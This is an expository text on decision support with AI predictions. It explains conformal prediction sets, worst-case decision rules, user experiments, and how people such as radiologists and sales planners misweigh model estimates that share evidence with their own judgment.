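| Top answer with confidence | One answer and a percentage | Compare the percentage with a threshold |
| Top-k list | The k likeliest answers, always the same number | Consider alternatives |
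| Prediction set | As many answers as it takes to reach a chosen coverage | Consider alternatives, and take a long list as a warning |
| Distribution display | Dots or a curve over a quantity, such as an arrival time | Read off the chance of any range |

A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, on average. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set does contain the true answer. The usual way to build prediction sets is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from 1999 onwards.

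### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained model and a set of *calibration cases*, which are past cases with known answers that were not used to train the model.

1. Choose a *non-conformity score*, which is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. The simplest is 1 minus the model's confidence in that answer.
2. Calculate this score for the true answer in each of the n calibration cases.
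3. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.10 for 90% coverage. Sort the scores from low to high and take the kth as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, put every answer whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 0.10, k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.88. The set then includes every answer the model gives a confidence of at least 0.12. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) give an example in which a model's confidence is 0.51 for basal cell carcinoma, 0.27 for squamous cell carcinoma and 0.13 for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. All three would be in the set. If the model's confidence in basal cell carcinoma had been 0.95, the set would contain only that diagnosis.

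The proof of coverage ranks the score of the new patient's true answer among the 99 calibration scores. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, so that the order of the 100 patients carries no information (*exchangeability*), the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. A poor model also reaches 90%, but with larger sets.

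### What the coverage figure leaves out

The 90% is an average over possible batches of calibration cases and new patients. A designer has only one batch, so the long-run coverage of the threshold set from it may be above or below 90%. The difference is typically about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 0.3 with 10,000.

Even with unlimited calibration data, coverage can vary a lot between patients. In the bedside example, the true answer has a non-conformity score of 0.02 for 490 of the 1,000 patients, 0.30 for 350, 0.70 for 150 and 0.98 for 10. The threshold for 95% coverage is 0.70. The 500 patients with a model score of 0.30 then get a set containing both "disease" and "no disease", and the other 500 get only "no disease". Coverage is 99%, above the target because so many scores are tied.

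With a target of 80%, the threshold drops to 0.30 and every patient gets the set "no disease". This set is right for 84% of patients, which meets the target, but wrong for all 160 who are sick. Among the 140 patients with both the higher score and the bedside sign, it is right for only 25%.

People often misread coverage as a statement about the case at hand. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, describes a 95% set containing diseases B and D as meaning that there is a 95% probability that this patient has one of the two. Hullman and colleagues compare this mistake to a common one about confidence intervals, and they found papers that call such sets "personalized". Without assumptions about how the data arise, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case.

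Designers can aim for the same coverage in several groups by setting a separate threshold for each. Lu and colleagues tried this with six skin types, using 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. At 90% coverage, their measure of the coverage gap between skin types barely fell, from 0.026 to 0.024. Some groups also got much longer prediction sets than others, and the corresponding measure for set length rose from 3.5 to 9.7.

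### Ways of using a set

A prediction set does not show which of its members is most likely, so people have to decide how to use it. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies, including some that participants in experiments had reported. They illustrate one strategy with three possible states, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The decision-maker then sees a 95% prediction set containing B and C.

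To get from beliefs to actions, suppose that the states are skin conditions and the losses are as follows.

| Action | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Treat for B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Treat for C | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Refer to a specialist | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without the prediction set, the doctor should refer the patient, because referral has a loss of 4 and the best treatment (the one for A) has an expected loss of 5.

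The doctor can use the prediction set to check their own answer. The doctor first thinks of A, finds that it is not in the set, and becomes doubtful. In Hullman and colleagues' version, the doctor gives the set a probability of 0.95, splits this 2 to 1 between B and C in proportion to their priors, and gives the remaining 0.05 to A. The doctor then treats for B, which has an expected loss of 3.67 under the doctor's probabilities.

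The doctor can restrict the choice to the prediction set, dropping A altogether and weighing B against C as before. Treating for B is still best. Ignoring answers outside the set saves effort, which matters more with a thousand possible answers than with three. Someone who can't examine every possibility may reasonably consider only a short list.

If the doctor takes B and C to be equally likely, treating for C is now best, with an expected loss of 3, compared with 5 for treating for B.

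To guard against the worst case, the doctor can ignore probabilities and compare the largest loss each action could bring if the true diagnosis is in the set. The largest loss is 10 for treating for B, 6 for treating for C and 4 for a referral, so the doctor refers the patient. If every wrong diagnosis were equally bad and referral were impossible, the largest losses would be equal and this rule could not choose between B and C.

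| Strategy | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Refer |
| Checking | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | Treat for B |
| Restricting | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Treat for B |
| Spreading evenly | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Treat for C |
| Worst case | none | none | none | Refer |

The same set therefore leads to three different actions. To choose correctly between them, the doctor would need to know how often this set appears with each condition. Suppose that, in the records of 1,200 patients, it appeared for 24 of the 600 with A, 120 of the 400 with B and 120 of the 200 with C. Given this set, the probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.09, 0.45 and 0.45, and the doctor should treat for C. The doctor who checked and then treated for B would have a true expected loss of 5.45, which is worse than referring everyone. But if the set had appeared for 240 patients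 with B and only 60 with C, treating for B would be right. Both cases are compatible with 95% coverage overall, although this set contains the true condition only 91% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second.

Checking goes wrong because the doctor treats 95% as the chance that this particular set contains the right answer, and assumes that possible sets never overlap, when B may appear with A in one set and with C in another. People may also extend the set to answers that resemble its members. If the set contains B but not A, and the two look much alike, a doctor who does this will still consider A possible and learn almost nothing from the set.

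Hullman and colleagues also note that an expert who knew exactly how photographs relate to conditions would learn nothing from a prediction set computed from the same photograph the expert sees. A prediction set can therefore help only people whose knowledge of that relationship is incomplete.

### When the worst-case rule is optimal

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that under certain conditions the best way to use a prediction set is to guard against the worst outcome it contains. The decision-maker must know nothing about the case except the set and its average coverage, and the error rate α must be below one half. The decision-maker must also aim to set a minimum payoff for each case, making these minimums as high as possible on average while ensuring that they hold in at least a share 1 − α of cases. In finance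 this goal is known as *value at risk*.

The rule is optimal when decision rules are judged by how well they do under the least favorable relationship between cases and outcomes that is compatible with the given coverage. In the skin example, referral is the only action that keeps the loss to 4 or less whether the patient has B or C.

Kiyani and colleagues also show that, for this goal, a well-designed set is as good as knowing every probability. To build one, the designer needs to know the losses. For a given case and level of coverage, the designer finds the action with the highest guaranteed payoff at that level, then includes in the set every state in which the action yields at least that payoff. The designer also varies coverage from case to case, with more where it lowers the payoff only a little and less where it lowers the payoff a lot. An ordinary conformal set, built without using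 the losses, may guarantee a lower payoff.

Many decision-makers are not this risk-averse. Hullman and colleagues accept that the worst-case rule may suit some medical decisions but note that it may not suit others. The rule can raise the average loss substantially. Suppose the doctor in the bedside example gets the 95% sets instead of probabilities and has no private information. For the 500 patients whose set contains both answers, the worst loss is 4 with treatment and 6 without, so the doctor treats them all. The doctor treats 350 healthy patients and misses 10 sick ones, for an average loss of 1.46 per patient. Treating nobody would have given an average loss of 0.96. Kiyani and colleagues themselves recommend calibrated probabilities for people who want to minimize their average loss.

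The rule is also incautious in one respect, because it ignores everything outside the set. It would recommend the same action whether A was a mild rash or a fatal disease. Other risk measures, such as conditional value at risk, account for the size of rare losses, but Kiyani and colleagues leave these aside.

The skin example assumes that the patient already has one of the conditions and that treatment doesn't change which one. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) covers decisions where the outcome depends on the action. For example, a doctor choosing between drugs sees how the patient responds only to the drug prescribed.

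### What clinicians want from a display

Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians from a large hospital system, with 5 to 20 years of experience in medical imaging, and used their answers to identify two possible uses for prediction sets. The first is to rule conditions out, as when doctors who suspect a stroke order a CT scan to check for bleeding in the brain before they give a clot-dissolving drug, which would make a bleed worse. The second is to rule conditions in, as when doctors in an emergency department with few beds need to pick out the patients who may have something serious and send the others home.

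These are proposals, since the clinicians had not worked with prediction sets. Using the sets to rule out a condition also requires high coverage among patients who have it, not just across all patients. If 3% of scanned patients have a bleed, 95% prediction sets could omit bleeds every time and still reach their target. A hospital would therefore need to set a separate threshold for bleeds.

One of the radiologists did not want exact figures ("Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%") and preferred a few verbal categories, from "highly confident" to "non-diagnostic". Two of the clinicians suggested that in some contexts the software should not show low-confidence predictions. Categories are quick to read but, like a recommendation to treat, they reflect someone's judgment about how much each kind of error matters.

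### How people perform with prediction sets

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared four displays in an online experiment with 600 people. Each person labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. The four displays were no prediction, the model's top answer with its softmax value, its top ten answers with softmax values, and a 95% prediction set without values. Everyone could choose a label that was not displayed. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the experimenters had corrupted the other twelve with effects such as blur, snow and frost. "Hard" photographs were those on which the model did badly.

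The table gives the estimated percentage of correct labels.

| Photographs | Average length of set | Top answer | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 55.6 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Corrupted, easy | 5.0 or 28.1 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |

Prediction sets did worst on the easy corrupted photographs, where the model's top answer was always right and the other labels could only distract, and best on the hard ones. On hard ordinary photographs with longer sets, which averaged 51.5 labels, people using sets were only 52.8% accurate. Across all photographs, average accuracy was similar for the three displays (63%, 64% and 66%), compared with 41% for people without predictions.

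Sets helped more than the other displays on the hard corrupted photographs partly because they contained the right label 90% of the time, while the top ten contained it 60% of the time in the third row of the table and 20% in the fourth. But sets did little or nothing for accuracy in the fourth row, where people without any prediction were right 52.2% of the time, about as often as people with sets and more often than people with the other two displays.

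Participants' own accounts match some of the strategies above. Of those shown prediction sets, about 39% said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, and about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether the set included it. On ordinary photographs, 90% of the people with sets took every answer from the set. People with sets did not always recognize the right label when they saw it, and when they mislabeled a hard ordinary photograph, the set had contained the right label 60% of the time.

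Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared conformal sets with top-three lists that had about the same coverage. In their preregistered randomized trial, 450 people each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The experimenters set the error rate so that both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task. They told participants the coverage but showed no softmax values.

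In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three, and the differences were statistically significant and medium-sized. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Since coverage was nearly equal, the gain must come from the length of the sets, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and varied with the model's confidence. People gained most from single-member sets, which show the model's top answer and signal that it is probably right. In a follow-up on the emotion task, a less efficient procedure produced fewer single-member sets and raised the average length from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

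Nobody in the trial saw probabilities, so it did not test whether a set is better than a short list with a calibrated probability beside each answer. Participants also had no private information, and on two of the three tasks they did worse with sets than the model did alone, so automation would have been more accurate. On one of those tasks, recognizing emotions, the model was right 67.2% of the time. People did better than the model on the object task, but for types of object that the model recognized poorly, such as batteries or blankets, sets tended to make people less accurate than they were on their own.

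### Short sets for guessers, high coverage for experts

How long a prediction set should be depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One is an expert who recognizes the right answer whenever the set contains it, so the expert's accuracy equals the set's coverage. The other picks an answer from the set at random. Suppose a designer can offer either three answers with 90% coverage or one answer with 70% coverage. The expert does better with three answers, being right 90% of the time instead of 70%, but the guesser does better with one, being right 70% of the time instead of 30%.

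Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were much closer to the expert. On the hard but ordinary photographs, with sets of about eight labels, the sets contained the correct label 90% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time, far more often than random picks would have been.

For the simulated expert, this equality also holds separately for each condition. An expert who relies on the set will miss a rare disease exactly as often as the set omits it, however well the expert would recognize it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* therefore adjusts the sets in favor of rare classes, which raises accuracy on the worst-served classes and slightly lowers it on the best-served ones.

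### Forcing people to choose from the set

Some systems only let people choose an answer from the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared such a system with one that let people pick any of 16 labels, and people did better with the restricted system. The best level of coverage depends on who is using the system, so the system has to learn it by trial. It can learn quickly because sets at different levels are nested. If someone finds the right answer in a long set, the system assumes they would also have found it in a shorter set that still contained it, so one response gives information about many levels.

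In the bedside example, a restriction can help or harm, depending on the coverage target. A doctor who relies on the sign alone has a loss of 0.624 per patient. If the 95% sets are binding, this doctor can't treat anyone with a score of 0.02 but can still follow the sign for everyone else. The loss falls to 0.47, the best that anyone could achieve with both signals, and the doctor never has to learn how to combine them. At a target of 80%, every set contains only "no disease", so the doctor can't treat anyone, whatever the sign shows, and the loss rises to 0.96.

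The successful restriction spares 49 healthy people an unnecessary treatment, but it also stops the doctor from treating seven sick people whom the doctor would have treated without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies this kind of harm, in which the system causes an error that the person would not have made alone. It gives a method for keeping the frequency of such harm below a limit the designer chooses, using only predictions that people made without the system. The method depends on an assumption that no data can verify. In recorded predictions from two studies, stricter limits on harm reduced accuracy.

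This objection is strongest where people have rare but decisive information that the model lacks. A binding prediction set would prevent a forecaster who has seen Professor Glotz's broken leg from acting on it. The image experiments could not show this drawback because participants saw the same picture as the model.

A hospital may also have several experts to consult about a case. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use conformal sets to choose which experts' labels to combine for each image. In simulations using labels that people gave in earlier studies, this was more accurate than simpler ways of choosing experts. The simulations do not show how experts would respond to seeing the sets.

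### Counting dots to catch a bus

Many decisions concern a quantity, such as a delivery date or next month's sales, for which a set of separate answers makes little sense. An interval suits these decisions better, but it fixes one level of probability for everyone. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared intervals with displays that show the whole distribution.

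In one experiment, 408 people decided when to go to a bus stop, 40 times in a row. They earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile and lost coins for waiting at the stop, and their pay depended on the total. After each choice, they found out when the bus had come. Each person used one of ten displays, including a control that showed only the most likely arrival time.

The most successful display was a *quantile dotplot* with 50 dots placed along a timeline, each standing for a 2% chance that the bus arrives around that time. A rider who accepts a 10% risk of missing the bus arrives when five dots have passed, and a rider with more to lose can arrive earlier. On average, people with this display made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty, and their choices were more consistent. A curve showing the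 chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public would find such curves difficult.

Some participants instead read a sentence that gave the chance of the bus arriving at a certain time or later. When the designer set that chance at 60% or 99%, people eventually did almost as well as with the better graphics, but at 85% they learned very little over the 40 trials. If a designer can't predict which percentage will suit users, a display that lets users read any percentage is safer.

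The conditions were favorable because the experimenters drew each arrival time from the same distribution they displayed, which made the display perfectly calibrated, and because riders got immediate feedback. Doctors often wait months for an outcome or never learn it, so they may not improve with practice in the same way.

### Which display suits which decision

For a choice between two actions, such as treating or not treating, a calibrated probability is the best starting point because users can apply their own thresholds to it. When there are only two possible answers, a prediction set can only contain one or both of them, so it discards most of the information in the probability unless users learn from experience what each set means.

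For a decision about a quantity, a quantile dotplot or cumulative curve has the same advantage over an interval, and the bus experiment suggests that ordinary people can use either.

When there are many possible answers, a prediction set is useful if it is short and the person can recognize the right answer in it. The set should be longer for experts than for people who would be guessing. If the model is usually right, showing its top answer with a confidence value will often work as well or better. If the sets for some type of case contain dozens of answers, the designer should test whether people do just as well without them.

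Clinicians who want to rule out a dangerous condition need prediction sets that are guaranteed to include it for at least a chosen share of the patients who have it. An organization that must keep losses below some level in nearly all cases can use prediction sets designed around its losses and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over each set, if it accepts a higher average loss.

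Private information is a reason to show probabilities even when there are many answers. In the skin example with the first set of records, B and C were equally probable and the doctor should have treated for C. Suppose the patient then mentions a symptom that is three times as common with B as with A or C. A doctor who knows the probabilities can multiply the odds of B by 3 and will correctly treat for B, but a doctor who sees only a list containing B and C can't do this calculation. If there are enough past cases to calibrate the probabilities, a designer can print one beside each answer in the set.

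## Allowing for how people weigh the model's estimate against their own judgment

Even with a well-chosen display, people still have to combine the model's estimate with what they know, and a useful estimate can make their decisions worse if they start ignoring their own information. In the bedside example, a doctor who relies on the sign alone has a loss of 0.624 per patient, and using the model's score as well could reduce it to 0.47. But if the doctor stops looking for the sign once there is a score on the screen, and follows the score alone, the doctor treats nobody and the loss rises to 0.96.

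The harm came from how the doctor used the score, so a designer needs to know which mistakes people make and how much harm those mistakes do.

### What the information is worth and what misuse costs

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the gain from assistance as the marginal value of the model's information minus the loss from misuse. The marginal value is how much that information would add for an ideal user, which an audit of past cases estimates. The loss from misuse is how much worse the person does than an ideal user who has the same signals.

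For the doctor who abandons the sign, the marginal value is 0.154 and the loss from misuse is 0.96 − 0.47 = 0.49. The gain is therefore 0.154 − 0.49 = −0.336, which matches the rise in the doctor's loss from 0.624 to 0.96.

This subtraction works for any loss. For squared error, Amin and colleagues also prove that the loss from misuse equals the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the ideal user's. A similar result holds for other *Bregman losses*, a class that includes the log loss common in machine learning. A designer who can approximate the ideal user's estimate from past cases can therefore see where people go wrong in new cases before the outcomes are known.

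A better model can add more value, but misusing it, for example by relying on it too heavily, can also do more harm. Improving the model's own accuracy may therefore leave its users no better off, or even worse off.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues concentrate on one kind of misuse, *correlation neglect*, which means treating two signals as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. A person and a model often share evidence, such as an X-ray or a sales history. Someone who makes this mistake sees the model's agreement as confirmation, even if the model used only information the person already had. The doctor who adjusted the score for a bedside sign that the model had already used made an extreme version of the same mistake.

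In their mathematical model, the state is a quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and there are many independent cues about it. The person's judgment is the average of the cues the person has seen, and the model's estimate is the average of the cues it has used. *Information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when the person has none of them, to 1, when the person has them all.

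The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means a better estimate. Precision is convenient to work with because when independent pieces of evidence are combined, their precisions add.

Suppose a planner is forecasting next month's sales. The planner's starting forecast, based on general experience, has a precision of 1. The planner has also read ten market reports, each with a precision of 0.4, for a total of 4. The model has used five such reports, so its precision is 2. Four of the five are among the planner's ten, so the overlap is 0.8.

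Without the model, the planner's expected squared error is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200.

Now the planner sees the model's forecast, treats it as independent, and weighs the starting forecast, the ten reports and the model in the ratio 1 : 4 : 2. If the evidence were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/7, or 0.143. But the planner is counting four of the reports twice. Amin and colleagues show that this adds 2λa/T² to the expected squared error, where a is the model's precision and T is the sum of the three precisions. Here that is 2 × 0.8 × 2/49 = 0.065, for a total of 0.208.

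A direct calculation gives the same answer. The errors of the starting forecast, the planner's average and the model's average have variances of 1, 1/4 and 1/2. The errors of the two averages have a covariance of 1/5 because the averages share reports. The variance of the weighted sum is (1 × 1 + 16 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 4 × 2 × 1/5)/49 = 10.2/49 = 0.208.

An ideal user would first remove the part of the model's forecast that the planner's average already predicts. If h is the precision of the planner's reports, the precision of what remains is (1 − λ)²/(1/a − λ²/h), which is 0.04/(0.5 − 0.16) = 0.118. The expected squared error is then 1/5.118, or 0.195.

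| Forecast | Weight on the model | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | none of the planner's evidence used | 0.333 |
| Planner alone | 0 | 0.200 |
| Planner with the model, ideal use | 0.11 | 0.195 |
| Planner with the model, double counting | 0.29 | 0.208 |

The marginal value of the model is only about 0.005, while double counting costs about 0.013, so the planner ends up 0.008 worse off.

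The planner would not notice becoming less accurate. Someone who takes the evidence to be independent expects a squared error of 0.143, so the planner would become more confident. A survey asking users whether the model helps them could therefore give a misleadingly good result.

The example also suggests a better design, in which the software shows the planner the new report itself. The model's forecast mixes that report with four old ones, and a planner who remembers only a general impression of the ten reports can't separate them. With the new report, the planner would have 11 distinct reports and could reach an expected squared error of 1/5.4, or 0.185. This improvement is about three times what an ideal user could get from the model's forecast. Amin and colleagues make the related recommendation to train models to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

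### When help turns to harm

The model helps this planner until the overlap λ is large enough that the expected error with double counting equals the planner's expected error without the model. Solving 1/7 + 4λ/49 = 1/5 gives λ = 0.7. Above that overlap, using the model increases the planner's expected error.

For other precisions, the cutoff is 1/2 + a/(2(p + h)), where p is the precision of the starting forecast. In the example, this is 1/2 + 2/10. Because the cutoff is always above 1/2, a person who neglects correlation benefits from the model whenever less than half of its evidence is familiar to them.

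A model that helps novices in a pilot study may harm the experts who will use it. Under the formula, the cutoff would fall to 0.6 for a more expert planner, with a precision of 9 instead of 4. Experts have probably also seen more of the model's evidence, so their overlap is likely to be higher.

A more precise model has a higher cutoff, but it may also become more accurate alone than the person is with its help. The table shows which option has the smallest expected error as the model improves, with the planner's precisions kept at 1 and 4.

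| Overlap | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never | Model precision below 7.4 | Above 7.4 |
| 0.8 | Below 3 | 3 to 4.4 | Above 4.4 |
| 0.95 | Below 4 | Never | Above 4 |

With an overlap of 0.4, a person assisted by the model does better than either the person or the model alone, until the model becomes very accurate. With an overlap of 0.8, a weak model makes the person's decisions worse, and the assisted person can do best only within a narrow range of model precision. Above an overlap of 0.9, the assisted person is never the best choice, and an organization should switch from the person alone to the model alone once the model is more precise than the person. The planner's model has a precision of 2, which is in the range where the planner should work alone.

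Amin and colleagues conclude that, as models improve, a model alone will eventually outperform a person using it, unless people learn to use models better. An ideal user would always do at least as well as the model alone, so this result comes entirely from misuse. It also depends on the model having enough information. In their framework, a model improves by using more of the cues it can access, and it stops improving once it has used them all. If much of the relevant evidence goes unrecorded, the model may never become good enough to replace the person.

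They also show that overlap stays about the same when a model improves by drawing more cues at random from the same sources, because the proportions of new and familiar cues stay roughly constant. More training on the same kind of records would therefore raise accuracy but leave the overlap about the same. To lower the overlap, a designer needs a different source of cues, such as a new sensor or test.

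These cutoffs are precise only under the theory's assumptions, which are normal distributions, squared error, and a person who knows the precision of every estimate and whose only mistake is ignoring the overlap. People may also trust their own judgment too much or make less effort once they have the AI model's answer, as an experiment on fact-checking found. There is not yet a standard way to measure overlap in a real workplace, which Amin and colleagues leave to future research. The theory is more useful for predicting that harm is likely when experienced people and a modest AI model look at much the same evidence.

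### Radiologists with and without a model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied such a case with 227 professional radiologists, who examined chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The study had four conditions: the X-ray alone, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both.

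The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of a set of abnormalities. The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists usually have this information, but privacy rules make it difficult to collect for training a model. The history was therefore private information in the sense used here.

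For each patient, radiologists used a slider to report the probability of each abnormality and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so Agarwal and colleagues had each of them work under several conditions. Most (159) read 60 patient cases, 15 under each of four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the model and then again with it.

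Definitive tests don't exist for many chest conditions, so the researchers used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. An abnormality counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 0.5. A radiologist's error was the gap between the probability they reported and this standard, and it averaged 0.22.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had a 0.85 chance of scoring a case with the abnormality higher than a case without it, which is a common measure of accuracy. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own reports achieved 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

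Yet on average, the model's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance, although the radiologists took them into account. Seeing the predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the model's by 18%. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The model's predictions improved some of the radiologists' diagnoses and worsened others, so a designer who looked only at the average would conclude that they made no difference. The predictions helped when the model gave an abnormality a very low probability and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were confident, correctly or not, that the patient did not have the abnormality.

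The model's effect also varied among radiologists, and about 48% of them improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research in which neither experience nor accuracy without the model reliably predicted who would benefit, although radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more.

### How the radiologists weighed the evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities that the same radiologist gave for the same patient with and without the model. They described each revised judgment with a formula in which the logarithm of the odds is

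b × (evidence from the model) + d × (the radiologist's own log odds).

The evidence from the model is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. For an ideal user, b and d are both 1, and the evidence includes only what the model adds to the radiologist's own information. When b is less than d, people give the model too little weight relative to their own judgment, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. Giving the model too much weight is *automation bias*.

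The researchers tested three versions of the formula. In one, radiologists treat the model's prediction as independent of what they themselves saw in the X-ray. In the other two, they allow for the connection, either within one abnormality or across several. The independent version fitted far better, with a misfit statistic of 3.25 against 32.22 and 29.27, and its estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists therefore gave the model too little weight and treated evidence it shared with them as if it were new.

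People who underweight a good model can still be harmed by it if they count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who has looked at a faint shadow thinks that this patient also has a 10% chance. The model gives 40%, which corresponds to six times the base-rate odds, so a radiologist who takes the prediction as independent treats it as strong evidence for the abnormality. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises to about 19%. But if the model's prediction rests entirely on the same shadow, there is no new evidence and the probability should stay at 10%.

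A prediction can even move people in the wrong direction. Suppose another radiologist sees an obvious shadow and estimates a 70% chance of the abnormality, and the model usually predicts about 80% for X-rays that look like this one. If the model predicts 40%, the radiologist might raise the estimate because 40% is above the base rate. But the radiologist should lower it, because 40% is surprisingly low for an X-ray that looks like this.

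Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by how the apparent evidence, which ignores the overlap, compares with the true additional evidence. The table shows how the radiologists' error changed when they saw the model's prediction, and how an ideal user's error would have changed.

| Apparent evidence compared with true evidence | Share of cases | Radiologists' error | Ideal user's error |
|---|---|---|---|
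| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists' changes nearly cancel out when weighted by their shares, which explains the flat average. The ideal user's error would have fallen by about 0.08, roughly a third of the average error. The 0.08 figure is less certain than the observed changes because it depends on the researchers' estimate of what the two signals jointly imply.

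Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, which improved their estimates. The data therefore do not support another possible explanation, that fear of liability leads radiologists to raise their estimates when the model does but never lower them.

The two mistakes, ignoring the overlap and giving the model too little weight, partly offset each other. In the first X-ray example, a radiologist who gave full weight to both sources would have gone from 10% to 40%, much further from the right answer than 19%. In the forecasting example, if the planner still ignores the overlap but gives the model only 26% of its proper weight, treating its precision as 0.52 instead of 2, the expected squared error is (1 + 4 + 0.135 + 0.832)/5.52² = 0.196, which is almost as low as with ideal use.

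Persuading this planner to trust the model fully would raise the error from 0.196 to 0.208, which is worse than having no model. When designers find that people underuse a model, they should check how much of its evidence those people already have before trying to increase their trust in it. If the overlap is high, designers should help them separate the new evidence from what they already have.

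Telling people what information the model used may not stop them from treating its predictions as independent of their own judgment. Before starting, the radiologists learned that the model used only the X-ray, read about its performance, saw 50 example cases with its predictions and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the model was inaccurate. They still treated its predictions as independent. The experiment had no group without these instructions, so the instructions may have helped somewhat. But a radiologist who knows that the model uses only the X-ray still doesn't know which shadow produced a 40% prediction, or whether the model would normally give a higher one for such a shadow.

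The radiologists in the experiment performed similarly to those who had originally diagnosed the patients, and the results were similar under several other definitions of the correct answer. Paying participants for accuracy made no significant difference. However, accuracy was measured against the judgment of a panel of experts, not the patient's true condition. The estimates of b and d also depend on the assumption that the radiologists' reported probabilities capture everything their own reading shares with the model's. The participants used the model for a limited number of cases, so the experiment does not show how months of practice with feedback would affect the results.

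### Giving the model the same weight every time

Radiologists and models work from the same image, but in other jobs people have separate facts to add, such as a promotion that isn't in the forecasting software's data. This makes it easier to recognize where their information overlaps with the model's, but people can make another mistake. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the model's, with nearly the same weight in every case. They call this *naive advice weighting*. It makes people follow the model too closely when they know something important that the model lacks, and not closely enough when they don't.

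Suppose that the model predicts routine demand for a store's products perfectly. For half of the products, a promotion that only the planner knows about adds 40 units. The planner includes the promotion in their own forecasts but misjudges routine demand by 20 units, too high as often as too low. The table gives the average squared error of several ways to forecast.

| Method | Products with a promotion | Other products | All products |
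|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| Planner alone | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Halfway between the two | 500 | 100 | 300 |
| Two thirds planner, one third model | 356 | 178 | 267 |
| Model plus 40 units when there is a promotion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

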